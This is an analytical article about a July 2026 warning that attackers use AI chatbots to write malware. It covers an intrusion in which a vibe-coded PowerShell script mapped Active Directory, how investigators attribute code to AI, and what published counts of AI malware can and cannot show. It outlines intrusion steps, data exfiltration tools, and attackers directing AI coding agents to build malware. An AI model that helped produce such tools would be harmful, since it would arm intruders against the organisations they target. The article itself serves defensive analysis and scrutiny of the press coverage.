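# Hackers' use of AI chatbots to write malware: the July 2026 warning and the evidence for it

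## What did the experts warn of, and what had they seen?

Malware is software written to harm a computer's owner, for example by stealing data or locking files. Criminals used to have to write it, buy it or copy it from others. They can now also use a large language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text and program code on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let people use these models through conversation. Professional programmers use them daily, but people who don't program can use them too. They describe what they want in ordinary language, try the result, and give the model any error messages until the program works. This is called vibe coding.

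On 3 June 2026 an intruder entered an organisation's network and ran a script (a short program) that seems to have been written with an AI chatbot. The only first-hand account is *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, which the security firm Huntress published on 8 July. *Huntress Uncovers ‘Vibe-Coded’ Malware Used to Map Active Directory Environments* (IT Security Guru, 2026) names the analysts as Jevon Ang and Dray Agha. Their account describes the script and warns that vibe coding, or having AI write the code, lets unsophisticated people make capable tools for crime, which older kinds of security software will have trouble recognising. On 13 July the technology site TechRadar covered the warning in *Vibe coded threats shift again* (Fadilpašić, 2026), under a headline saying that hackers were using AI chatbots to write malware. A second version of the headline, for sharing on social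 media, began with "Experts warn", referring only to Huntress' analysts.

Three people with backgrounds in US military and intelligence cyber operations founded Huntress in 2015, according to Contrary Research. They wanted to catch intruders in the networks of small and mid-sized businesses, which established security vendors had served poorly. A firm with such customers sees many ordinary break-ins, and the one on 3 June was ordinary in nearly every respect.

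### The intrusion, step by step

The attacker got in with a working username and password. Huntress does not explain how these had leaked, but says the context suggested that the attacker entered through the organisation's VPN, the service staff use to connect from outside. The attacker used the credentials to open a remote-desktop session on a Windows server inside the network, which gave the same control as sitting at the machine. The attacker then put some tools in a folder where intruders often keep them.

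Within minutes the attacker ran the script to map the organisation's Active Directory, Microsoft's system for recording and managing users, computers and permissions. The script looked for the domain controller, the server that holds this directory, and then listed the users, computers, groups, subdivisions of the network and other domains with which the organisation had a trust relationship. It saved the lists as spreadsheets, summarised the results in a formatted web page, and packed everything into one compressed file.

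About half an hour later, the attacker started s5cmd, a legitimate program for moving files quickly to and from Amazon's cloud storage. Huntress has often seen intruders use it to copy stolen data out of a network. The attacker took a first batch of files from the server. In the last step Huntress describes, the attacker then ran SharpShares, a known tool that finds shared folders on a network, to look for more files worth taking.

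Intruders map the network early in many intrusions because someone who has just logged in to one server with a stolen account knows very little about the rest of it. The directory shows which accounts belong to administrators, which machines exist and what they are probably for, and which neighbouring domains might accept the same logins. Reading it doesn't usually require special privileges. Active Directory lets ordinary accounts look up much of its content because staff and their software need to find colleagues, printers and file servers.

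Attackers had tools for this long before chatbots could program. Huntress mentions several that anyone can download, including BloodHound and its companion SharpHound, which collects much the same information and which both security testers and criminals use. The attacker of 3 June therefore used a new script to do what free software already did well.

### What the AI contributed

The script was the only thing the attacker used that came from a model. The stolen credentials, the remote login, the choice of folder, the file-transfer program and the tool for finding shared folders were all conventional. Huntress rebuilt the script from a log that Windows can keep of code written in PowerShell, its built-in language for administrators. Huntress considers the script "undeniably" AI-generated because of features such as a made-up server name that the attacker had left in the code.

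The script's effect on the outcome is unclear, but on the published facts, the theft could have gone ahead in much the same way without it. The first files stolen came from the server the attacker was already using, so finding them did not require a map of the network. For the second round, the attacker used SharpShares, a ready-made tool. Huntress does not report that the attacker used the script's results, but they may have guided the search for more files, or the attacker may have kept them for a later visit.

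Convenience explains the attacker's use of AI at least as well as a wish to evade security software does. The attacker needed a list of users and computers, and asked a chatbot for a program that makes one. Evasion is also a plausible motive, because, as Huntress points out, security products recognise SharpHound at once, whereas a new script matches nothing they know. But the attacker then used SharpShares, which defenders also know by name, and an attacker who consistently cared about evasion would be unlikely to do that.

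Readers who take "malware" to mean a virus will think the chatbot produced something more dangerous than it did. The script read a directory and wrote a report, which an administrator taking stock of a network might also want. It did not lock files, steal passwords or open a back door. It was harmful because of who ran it, where, and what came next. Huntress calls it malware, as did all the coverage, and the security industry commonly uses the word for any program that an intruder brings along.

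### Code from a model, malware that queries one, and attacks by agents

The model's work was over before the script reached the server. The script had no connection to any AI service, and a human attacker decided when to run it and what to do afterwards. This is AI-written malware, which means malware whose code a model wrote, wholly or partly, before the attack. News reports often confuse it with two other things, which raise different problems for defenders.

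One kind is malware that queries a model while it runs, to get text, code or instructions. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by the security firm SentinelOne, distinguishes it from ordinary malware, which carries its harmful code inside it, because a model generates the code after the program has started. An example from September 2026 is CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before it selects its next action, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself*. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* had already reported in November 2025 that attackers were using tools in live operations that change their behaviour while running. Such malware depends on an outside service or on a model that it brings along. Defenders can look for its traffic to an outside service, but the script of 3 June produced no such traffic.

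In the other case, the AI conducts the attack itself, and there may be no notable malware. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of steps, such as writing, running and correcting a program. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described intrusions of this sort. The intruders had attacked real victims with agent software of a type made for penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its network and find the weak points. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in one hour. People may still be involved in such attacks. Microsoft said that an AI agent had driven an attack involving the software company ConnectWise. Huntress found its own data consistent with that, but its summary in *AI, Scripts, Operator* was "scripted tooling, steered by an operator".

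The boundaries are not sharp. In *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, from November 2026, the security firm Symantec describes a September intrusion in which the attackers at first typed their own commands, with spelling mistakes, and security software stopped every harmful program they tried to start. The next day, for almost two hours, they submitted long scripts without errors, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. Within minutes they were collecting credentials and moving to other machines. A model apparently wrote code during the attack and in response to it, whether or not that makes it an agent. It also seems to have helped the attack progress, which nobody has shown for the script of 3 June.

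Counts of "AI malware" can mislead when they mix these categories. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). They ranged from programs that merely borrowed the name of an AI product, through code that a model had written, to agents working in a loop. Most were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions that had never reached a working network. Only 12 had turned up on computers protected by the company's main endpoint product. These figures suggest that some reporting has exaggerated the threat, but they don't show how often attackers use a chatbot in the way the intruder of 3 June did, because a script that exists in one copy on one victim's server is unlikely to end up in anyone's collection.

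The July warning concerned only AI-written malware. By November, Google's analysts reported in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attackers were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. So using AI to write malware was already one of the simpler and older ways criminals used AI when it made headlines in July. Researchers had suspected it before. TechRadar's *This new PowerShell malware looks like it was written by AI* described an earlier script from the criminal group TA547 that had the tidy comments one expects from a model. The researchers in that case thought it changed nothing for defenders.

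### Two statements from one report

Huntress begins its report's section on the attack by writing that "AI isn't changing the game by any means during this incident." The analysts say the attack followed the same smash-and-grab steps they had seen for years, with AI added at selected points. But in the conclusion, Huntress writes that vibe coding "lowers the barrier to entry for cybercrime" and lets unsophisticated people produce "highly capable, evasive tooling on the fly".

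The two statements do not contradict each other, since AI could leave the methods of attack unchanged and still increase the number of attackers. But almost all the evidence in the report concerns the first statement. It shows a familiar attack with one unfamiliar component. To support the second, the analysts would have to show that this attacker lacked the skill to carry out the attack without AI, and they say little about the attacker's skill beyond what the script suggests. The attacker left an invented server name in the code, and either was careless, did not understand the code, or knew that it would make no difference. But the attacker also had working credentials, knew which tools to bring, and started copying data out within about half an hour.

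The wording of the conclusion is also stronger than the analysis before it. Huntress calls the script "evasive" there, but in the body of the report describes it as aggressive and noisy and says that it made no attempt to hide its functions. It was evasive only in that no security product could have had a copy of it on file. Huntress also writes that combining old methods with AI lets attackers move "faster than ever". But the attacker ran the script within minutes of logging in, so it must have been ready or nearly so, and a downloaded tool would have been just as quick to start. If AI saved time, it did so during preparation, about which the report has no information.

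Huntress had been less impressed by AI in an earlier review, *Reflecting on AI in 2025*, which described several attacks in which the firm suspected AI-written code. In one, the attacker's script for stealing passwords was so clumsy that the analysts concluded that AI cannot compensate for gaps in an adversary's skill. Another attacker's script, aimed at a non-profit's backup software, failed to run. A third attacker's first script had no working way to send the stolen data anywhere, the second reported success while searching for the wrong thing, and the third worked. Yet the review also lists a lower barrier for less skilled operators among AI's typical effects. The third attacker's case could support both judgements, since two tools failed but a working one followed soon afterwards, apparently without the attacker having learned much in between.

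The public mostly heard the alarming side. No headline quoted the statement about the lower barrier, but all of them led with AI and none with the sameness of the attack. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) is typical. TechRadar's headline went furthest, making a general claim about hackers from one attacker and one script. The articles themselves varied more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* quoted both the statement about the lower barrier and the one that AI was not changing the game. So did Paganini (2026), in *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, on the news site Security Affairs. IT Security Guru also made clear that the fundamentals of the attack had not changed, and SC Media mentioned the familiar pattern in passing. Fadilpašić's TechRadar article, which had the best-known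 headline, left out the statement that AI was not changing the game.

The articles, including a notice about the intrusion from UZCERT, Uzbekistan's computer emergency team, all go back to the same report, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. Other cases provide some independent support. Investigators at Sophos, another security firm, found a set of partly AI-generated attack tools that included a panel for exploring Active Directory, but stressed that people still directed the work, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Use AI Tools to Automate Active Directory Discovery*. Robert McArdle of the security company Trend Micro said in ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* that criminals discuss vibe coding on their forums and that the company had seen malware that seemed to be made that way.

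### Gaps in the account

Huntress does not name the model. The attacker may have used a commercial chatbot, whose developer tries to prevent misuse through refusals, monitoring, account bans and other safeguards. The attacker may equally have used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify outside its developer's control. The analysts infer a back-and-forth conversation from the script's title, which describes a fully fixed version, but no record of that conversation has emerged. TechRadar's reference to "AI chatbots" is a reasonable guess.

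The attacker is also unknown. Huntress attributes the intrusion to no group or country and does not indicate whether the person had done this before. It does not identify the victim, even by industry or size. It implies that data left the network, but does not say what data or how much, and mentions no ransom demand or later use of the files. Huntress also calls the script single-use and predicts that it will probably never appear again in the same form. But the invented server name suggests that the attacker had not tailored the code to this victim, and the same person could have run the same file elsewhere the following week.

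Some of the press filled these gaps. Fadilpašić wrote that the attackers had been "detected and removed". Huntress did not report this, although it did report such a removal in one of its 2025 cases. Paganini wrote that Huntress' monitoring had caught the activity by its behaviour, and IT Security Guru said much the same. The report does include an extract from the firm's monitoring system that identifies the attacker's actions. It does not say when the alert came or whether anyone stopped the activity as a result, and the order of events suggests that the attacker had already taken the first files before looking for more. There were also smaller errors. Infosecurity Magazine counted SharpShares, a tool for finding shared folders, among the legitimate cloud tools that carried the data out. TechRadar's social media teaser asked how to spot an attack "when signatures and behaviors can no longer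 be used", but Huntress' analysts recommend watching behaviour precisely because AI cannot easily change it.

That advice suits Huntress' business. According to the product list that accompanies its later articles, the firm sells software that monitors individual machines and a managed SIEM, a service that gathers the logs of an organisation's computers in one place and searches them for signs of attack. In the July report, Huntress tells defenders to give up "rigid, signature-based thinking" and then presents its own SIEM as able to see what the older methods miss. This commercial interest is no reason to dismiss what Huntress found, since nearly all public knowledge of such intrusions comes from companies in the same position, which have access to the victims' machines. The statement that AI was not changing the game does not help sales, so it can be taken more or less at face value. The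 statements about capable, evasive tools in the hands of the unskilled could help sales, so they need support from other sources.

### The claims to test

Together, the report and its coverage make three claims. The simplest is that attackers use AI to write malware. One good case is enough to show that this happens, provided Huntress is right about where the script came from, but not that it is common, which is what readers will take "hackers are using AI chatbots" to mean.

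Another claim is that AI helps unskilled attackers. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. A novice, a person with little or no training in the task, could already download BloodHound, and security professionals have long dismissively called novice attackers who rely on other people's tools "script kiddies". If a chatbot only replaces the download, the uplift is close to zero. It is larger if the chatbot also explains what to do next, fixes what fails and produces tools that nobody has put online. The uplift in the 3 June intrusion is unknown, because nobody knows what the attacker would have done without a model.

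Finally, Huntress argues that signature detection, which recognises malware by matching a file or its text against known examples, fails against a script that has never existed before. Press reports put this more strongly, with SC Media calling signature methods "ineffective" and Infosecurity Magazine calling them "useless". The argument is sound, but it applies equally to a new script written by hand. Huntress does not report which security products were running on the server, or whether any of them examined the script and let it pass. It recommends behavioural detection instead, which recognises malware by what it does on a computer or network.

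## How can investigators tell that AI wrote a program?

A program file does not record who or what wrote it. To establish that a model produced some code, investigators must either find records of how the attacker made it, such as saved chatbot conversations, or argue from the code's style. Huntress had no such records for the script of 3 June, so its analysts' conclusion that the attacker used AI depends on four features of the script's text.

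### Four signs in one script

Huntress infers that the script came from a conversation with a chatbot because its title includes "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". Chatbots do label corrected code like this, and few people would give such a title to a program for their own use. But people who post scripts on forums often make the same claims to attract downloads, and an attacker who copied a script from a forum would have copied its title too. The title is good evidence that somebody corrected the script repeatedly, but weaker evidence that a model did.

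The analysts found the invented server name the most telling sign of AI use. It is a placeholder, a value that the user should replace, and a model that lacks the real name will often supply one. But manuals and code templates also contain invented example names. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye, vice-president for threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, reports still seeing placeholder names in malware. Kaye reads them as a sign of example code from the internet, which attackers used to copy by hand and may now get through a model. The placeholder therefore suggests that the attacker did not write that part of the script, but it does not show where that part came from.

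The script also tries five ways of finding the domain controller, one after another. Huntress argues that a human would pick the best one or two, while a model told to make sure the search works will include every method it can. Models do tend to add code for failures the user will never encounter. But a programmer writing for unfamiliar networks also has reason to include alternatives, as does someone who patches a script each time it fails somewhere. The fifth method just falls back on the invented server name instead of searching, and that name is itself one of the four signs, so these two signs are not separate pieces of evidence.

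Finally, the script prints its messages in several colours and summarises its results in a formatted web page. A thief has little use for either, and the analysts think the model added the web page without being asked. But PowerShell has built-in functions for both, and administrators use them in their scripts. Models learned to program partly from such scripts. The colours and web page therefore distinguish this script from most malware, but hardly from an administrator's ordinary work.

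A single human explanation could cover all four signs, though it is harder to find than a separate one for each. An amateur might have written an inventory script to share with other administrators, repaired it after complaints, made its output attractive, and put in an example server name for users to change. The attacker could then have downloaded it. The file's name, Untitled1, is the default in Microsoft's PowerShell editor, which fits someone pasting in text from a web page or a chat window. Huntress says that the script had never existed before, which would rule out a download, but it does not explain how the analysts established this.

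A model is still the more likely source, because by mid-2026 asking a chatbot was the easiest way to get such a script, and all four features are typical of AI-written code. "Very probably AI-generated" would have been a fair conclusion, but style alone is not enough evidence to call the script "undeniably" AI-generated.

### Cases with a record of the work

Better evidence comes from outside the program. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* describes an intrusion at a financial services organisation in which the attacker installed a custom tool for controlling a computer remotely. The tool received its orders through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The investigators matched it to a public project on GitHub, a site that stores programmers' code and records every change and the account that made it. Sophos links one of the project's two accounts to the attacker. The other, named "claude",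 was Anthropic's model Claude working as a coding agent under a person's direction. Over several days the two accounts added features, removed some, and made the tool easier to install. The project also contained a written plan of the tool's design and documentation for a framework that gives coding agents extra skills.

Investigators don't have to guess from comments or colours in this case, which is among the hardest to dispute of the published cases with a real victim. Sophos slightly overstates the certainty when it writes that the case required no analytical assessment. Linking the human account to the attacker is itself an assessment, and a programmer can enter any name as the author of a change. But it is hard to see why anyone would fake an AI agent's contributions to a project publicly described as a tool for managing the owner's own computers.

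Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) draws on similar material. VoidLink is an advanced set of malware for Linux systems and cloud services, and the analysts at first took it for the work of a well-funded team. Then they found the developer's files in a server folder that anyone could open. The files included instructions to TRAE SOLO, an AI coding assistant, and plans for three teams to work for 30 weeks. But test results in the files showed a working program of more than 88,000 lines about a week after the project began. The analysts concluded that a model had written the plans and most of the code, probably for a single developer.

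The researchers also gave the recovered plans to a version of the same coding tool, which began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This resemblance alone would prove little, since human programmers following such detailed plans might also have written similar code, though they could not have done it in a week.

Investigators sometimes have the attacker's conversations with the AI. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save logs of what the user typed, and Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) analyses a collection of logs and related files that attackers left behind. In one log, a person developing a tool for flooding websites with traffic asks questions that show little understanding of the code, so the log is evidence about the person as well as the program. For another operation, which harvested passwords and access keys,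 Cisco Talos recovered no conversation, only the operator's standing instructions to the AI and the tools and results that came out of it.

The company that runs a model can also see how people use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of these operations matched Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security firm ReversingLabs had identified the group's malware weeks before Anthropic's report appeared. It had received five versions of one component within 25 days, which fits Anthropic's account of an operator who had a model rebuild the program repeatedly. But ReversingLabs did not have the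 chats, and it says its own data cannot show whether AI caused the pattern.

Each provider's records cover only the use of its own models. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider has a record of it.

### Cases that rest on style

In a case from May 2026, Google had only a program as evidence, but it contained better clues than the one Huntress found. Criminals had prepared an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a popular administration tool. The flaw was a zero-day, one the tool's maker did not yet know about, and it let someone with a valid password get past the second login check. Google's analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. They did not think the model was Google's own, Gemini, so they presumably had no conversation to look up.

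Their evidence included long explanatory comments, detailed help menus and a textbook style, all of which a tidy human programmer might also produce. The invented severity score seems to be stronger evidence. Security specialists rate flaws on a common scale from 0 to 10, and published descriptions of flaws usually give the rating. This flaw couldn't have had an official published rating because the software's maker didn't know about it, and a criminal has no need for one in an attack script. A model trained on thousands of security notices, most of them with a score, may well add one anyway. A person might have started from a template with a space for the score, but would then have had to make up a number for no reason.

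Google mentions a similar sign in CANFAIL, malware from suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Comments in the malware's code label the blocks that the program does not use. Those blocks were probably there to mislead analysts, so an attacker writing by hand would be unlikely to have labelled them.

There is less evidence that a model also helped find the zero-day. The exploit's style is evidence only of who wrote it. Google argues that a model helped with the discovery because the flaw was a logic error of a type that models are good at finding and conventional scanning tools miss, but people who read code carefully also find such errors. The phrase "high confidence" expresses the analysts' judgement rather than a measured accuracy rate.

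The weakest of these cases is a ransomware attack, in which the intruder locks the victim's files and demands payment. Sophos lists several indicators that a model wrote some of the tools. One script had a uniform structure and comments describing each step. Another had comments in Mandarin, although attackers rarely comment code they are trying to disguise. Before the ransomware ran, the intruder tested the system with a methodical set of dummy files. The ransomware was so crude that it encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand. The name of the attacker's computer also appeared in an online project for adapting Qwen3.5, an open-weight model.

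None of this evidence is strong. The computer's name looks like the default for a Mac Studio that a user called "mac" has set up in Chinese, so many machines could share it. The comments are signs of the kind already discussed. Huntress treated excessive polish as a sign of AI, and here the gross mistake in the ransomware counts as one too. Models produce both, but so do people, and if neat code and broken code both count as evidence, almost any program could be attributed to AI. Sophos calls the evidence circumstantial and says that nobody should treat it as proof.

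Unit 42 found seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware that the developer had built within six days in January 2025, and thought that pace suggested help from an AI model. But programmers often build a program several times a day while fixing it, so the number of versions is weak evidence without knowing how much changed between them. The 88,000 lines of VoidLink written in a week are much harder to explain without AI.

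### What a sign is worth

A sign's value as evidence depends less on how often it appears in AI-written code than on how often it appears in code written by people. Suppose that investigators have 1,000 malicious samples, that a model wrote 100 of them, and that the signs appear in 80 of those 100. The investigators correctly flag those 80, but they also flag some of the 900 samples that people wrote. The share of flagged samples that a model wrote depends on how many of those 900 they flag.

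| Illustrative figures | Signs in 10% of human-written code | Signs in 1% of human-written code |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written samples with the signs | 80 | 80 |
| Human-written samples with the signs | 90 | 9 |
| Chance that a flagged sample is AI-written | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 80 ÷ 89 = 90% |

In general, let p be the share of samples that are AI-written, s the share of those that show the signs, and f the share of human-written samples that show them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged sample is AI-written is ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f). The signs are equally common in AI-written code in both columns, so an analyst who knew only that they are "typical of AI" would find them equally convincing in each, even though most of the flagged samples in the first column would be human-written.

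The probability that a flagged sample is AI-written also depends on the share of all samples that AI wrote. If that share were half, the probability would be 89% even with the higher error rate. An investigator who already believes that most attackers use AI will therefore be more confident than a sceptic that AI wrote a given script, and both can be reasoning correctly.

Huntress does not report how often its four signs occur in human-written scripts. It is also unclear which human-written scripts should be used for comparison. Comments and coloured text are rare in malware, which would make them strong evidence of AI, but they are common in administrators' scripts, which attackers also borrow. The signs' frequencies can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent. Two independent signs that each occurred in 10% of human-written scripts would occur together in 1%. If both came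 from the habit of writing templates for others, they would usually occur together, and the second would add almost no evidence.

Software can measure such error rates, at least for ordinary code. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made two versions of one language model, one adapted to machine-written files and the other to human-written files. Their detector compares how likely each piece of a file is according to the two versions. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the human files in their test, the best versions of the detector caught 48% of the files in which a model had written or changed anything, on average over six kinds of AI involvement. Six older methods, which rely on how predictable the code is, caught less than 1%.

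The detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of a fresh set of 19,445 human-written files from projects created before 2022. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and the illustrative 10% share of AI-written samples, a flagged file would have about an 84% chance of being AI-written. But Xu and colleagues used code from public projects, not malware, which is often disguised and may be very short. The detector also did much worse when a model had only filled gaps in a human's file than when it had written the whole file. Attackers who use a model to repair or extend existing tools produce files of this mixed kind.

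"AI-written" is a loose description. A model may have designed a program, written one function, or only tidied the layout and added comments to a person's work, and comments are among the signs analysts rely on most. Kaye told Zorz that comments disappear when a programmer compiles a program, or translates it into a form the computer can run directly. Log messages may survive, and Kaye looks for ones with uniform wording, good spelling or emojis, but she warns that not all code with these features comes from a model. Identifying AI's role is even harder if the author has also disguised the program. As of November 2026, Kaye had not, to her knowledge, taken apart any malware written fully by AI in her current job.

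### The cases that nobody recognises

Most of the well-documented cases were discovered because somebody was careless. VoidLink's developer left a folder open, and the Slack-controlled tool's developer worked in a public project. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers accidentally exposed the material in the Cisco Talos study. Even the June script would have been less conspicuous if the attacker had replaced the server name. Careful attackers leave fewer traces, and their programs pass as human work or go unnoticed.

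This is a selection effect, because the cases that investigators can study differ systematically from those they can't. The known cases probably understate how many attackers use AI, since some of the use is invisible. They probably also make these attackers look less skilled than they are, because people who don't understand a program are less likely to notice an example value or a telltale comment in it. Collections of files with traces of AI, such as the one by the security firm Arctic Wolf, are subject to the same bias.

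Check Point's analysts saw this in their own work, and asked how many other advanced programs had been built with AI without leaving evidence of it. In March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) added that more capable users also leave far fewer traces on open criminal forums, where most of the observable evidence comes from people with crude methods. It recommends that defenders assume AI involvement by default, even without visible signs. That is a reasonable precaution, but it would be useless for counting cases of AI use because every program would be included.

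The effect has limits, because careless attackers are not always unskilled. VoidLink's developer was evidently capable but secured a server badly. Other errors work in the opposite direction. Analysts inflate the number of cases when they wrongly attribute human-written scripts to a model, and AI companies tend to publish their most striking cases. Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. A reader who knew only such reports would think AI-using attackers more sophisticated than they are. The published cases therefore over-represent both clumsy people who gave themselves away and impressive operations that a provider chose to describe, and under-represent those in between.

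### The person behind the model

Proof that a model wrote a program would not identify the person who asked for it. Analysts have traditionally linked attacks through an author's habits, such as preferred names, recurring mistakes or the language of the comments. Code from a popular model has that model's habits, so different users' programs share them. The Mandarin comments in the ransomware case suggest that someone wanted to read Mandarin, but a model will write them for anyone who asks. Trend Micro's *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* describes how AI also makes it easier for attackers to copy techniques that researchers have published about other groups, which confuses analysts who identify groups by technique alone. Criminals also trade and share tools, so the person who ran a program may not be the one who prompted the model.

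AI authorship does not reveal how skilled the attacker was. Expert programmers use models to save time and novices use them because they have no alternative, but both may produce much the same script for a simple task. In March 2026, the threat researcher Selena Larson said on The CyberWire's *Only Malware in the Building* that she and her colleagues had seen AI-written malware from developers who clearly did not know what they were doing and from fairly good developers who now worked faster. Cisco Talos found a similar range in the logs, from novices to people who built highly sophisticated systems.

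Polished code used to suggest an experienced author or a large team, but VoidLink shows that this inference can now be badly wrong. Faulty code can mislead too. In the ransomware case, the intruder handled the earlier stages of the attack competently, then used a program that encrypted its own ransom note. An analyst who saw only that program would have taken the intruder for a beginner. Even when investigators can judge an attacker's skill, it may be a poor measure of danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a year of Anthropic's investigations and found patterns that challenge the usual assumption that an attacker's sophistication, or range of techniques, indicates the level of risk.

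## How often do attackers use AI, and for what?

Investigators often can't tell whether a model wrote a program, so nobody has a reliable figure for how much malware comes from AI. In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that one could now assume all attackers were using AI "in some capacity". That assumption is probably true, but it covers someone who has a chatbot correct the spelling of a fraudulent email as well as someone who has it write ransomware.

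Two security firms have published counts. Arctic Wolf found more than 22,000 files with traces of AI in about a year. Over a partly overlapping year, Sophos found three intrusions at its customers in which the attackers had used AI as a tool. Both counts can be accurate, because Arctic Wolf counted files and Sophos counted intrusions.

### Files with traces of AI

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Arctic Wolf searched several malware repositories, which are collections of suspicious files that security companies, researchers and others have submitted. Its analysts wrote search rules for traces of AI, and 22,331 different files matched. Some rules matched features typical of chatbot code, such as tutorial-like comments, numbered task lists, headings in the format chatbots use, and emojis. Others matched programs that contact an AI model while they run.

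The strongest evidence among these traces, by far, is the numbered source references that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot adds to its answers when it searches the web. Arctic Wolf found such references in the middle of program code, where they have no function. Hardly anyone would type them by hand, so somebody almost certainly copied the chatbot's answer without removing them. Comments and emojis are weaker evidence, and the total of 22,331 includes files with either kind.

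The files included password stealers, programs for controlling a computer remotely, and ransomware. Their quality varied widely. One password stealer, NyxStealer, was a commercial product that its makers had improved over six generations. Another program, which contained DeepSeek's name throughout, could spread between poorly secured servers and use them to mine cryptocurrency. As its name suggested, it also included a rootkit, software that hides deep inside an operating system, but bugs kept that part from working.

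A few samples could not run. Many of these tried to load a well-known Windows hacking program as if it were a Python library. No such library exists, so Python stops with an error before anything harmful happens. The analysts think these files come from people who are learning and keep changing their prompts until something works. That is plausible, but the files would look the same if whoever wrote them had given up.

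### Why the files do not give a percentage

Arctic Wolf concludes that attackers now routinely use AI to help write their code. The 22,331 files it found show that many people do this, or that some people do it a lot. They cannot show what share of malware AI writes, because Arctic Wolf chose them for their traces of AI and doesn't say how many files it searched. They would be 2.2% of a million files, but 0.02% of 100 million.

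The number of matches is also a poor estimate of the number of AI-written malicious programs. The true number is the number of matches that really are AI-written malware, divided by the share of all AI-written malware in the repositories that the rules catch. If only 30% of the 22,331 matches are genuine but the rules catch 90% of the AI-written malware, the repositories contain about 7,400 such programs. If 90% are genuine but the rules catch only 10%, the total is about 201,000. These percentages are invented, but no published evidence excludes either pair.

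Counting files also doesn't show how many attackers there are, because one person who has a model produce a new version every day adds 30 files in a month. Models make new versions easy to produce, so the number of files may grow much faster than the number of people making them.

The same caution applies to the finding about DeepSeek. More than half of the samples that analysts reviewed by hand had file names beginning with DeepSeek's name, and Arctic Wolf says DeepSeek's R1 model had an outsized influence. But a model's use is far easier to detect when its name and source references remain in the files. Arctic Wolf also describes a sudden jump in malware soon after R1 came out in January 2025, but the study period starts in February, so there are no earlier months for comparison.

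Only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, had links to known groups or targeted attacks. Arctic Wolf says that the overwhelming majority of the rest came from unknown or less skilled people. Those people are certainly unknown, but the lack of a link to a known group is weak evidence of how skilled they are. Skilled malware writers are also the most likely to remove the traces that the rules detect.

### What "undetected" can mean

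Arctic Wolf found that 39% of the files, about 8,700, had no detections by signature-based antivirus software when its analysts collected them. Repositories commonly scan each file with dozens of antivirus products and record how many flag it. Another 16% of the files had 40 or more detections, which leaves 45% with between one and 39.

Arctic Wolf thinks the 39% reflects deliberate evasion or newly written programs. Deliberate evasion means testing a program against antivirus software and changing it until the software no longer detects it. A new program may go undetected without any such changes because no antivirus company has seen it yet. The figure was measured when the files were collected, and companies keep adding signatures, so some of the 8,700 files may have had many detections a month later.

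There are two less worrying explanations for the lack of detections. Some of the files may be broken, and antivirus companies have little reason to write a signature for a script that stops at its first line and harms nobody. Others may be harmless, in which case antivirus programs are right not to flag them. People also submit security tests, exercises and ordinary programs that made somebody suspicious to repositories. Vibe-coded programs of every sort have conversational comments and emojis, so a rule that looks for these can match an innocent program.

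Nobody knows how the 39% divides among these explanations. Determining whether AI contributed to it would also require a comparison with new human-written files from the same repositories.

### A year of intrusions

Sophos monitors customers' computers, investigates alarms and responds to attacks. Between 2 July 2025 and 29 June 2026, it tagged 86 cases for AI involvement. Its analysts reviewed each case and confirmed only 34 as attacks involving AI. In another 25, programmers' own AI tools had set off alarms for suspicious behaviour, and there was no attack. The remaining 27 only happened to contain an AI-related keyword.

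The analysts then added four cases from their own investigations, for a total of 38. Sophos sorts them by whether the attackers used AI or exploited other people's interest in it. Sophos doesn't publish the following breakdown, but it is the only one consistent with its descriptions of the cases.

| | Tagged and confirmed | Added by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers abused AI products or brands | 34 | 1 | 35 |
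| Attackers used AI as a tool | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 4 | 38 |

The 35 cases of abuse have little to do with the July warning. In 30 of them, attackers imitated AI software, mostly with fake installers. They imitated Claude most often, in 26 cases. Typically, someone searched for an AI programming tool, landed on a copy of its website, often through a malicious advertisement, and followed instructions that installed malware. In two other cases, attackers had planted harmful code in software packages for AI development. Criminals have long imitated popular products, and none of these attacks required them to use AI. Calling the 38 cases "AI attacks" would be accurate in a sense but would badly mislead readers about what the attackers did.

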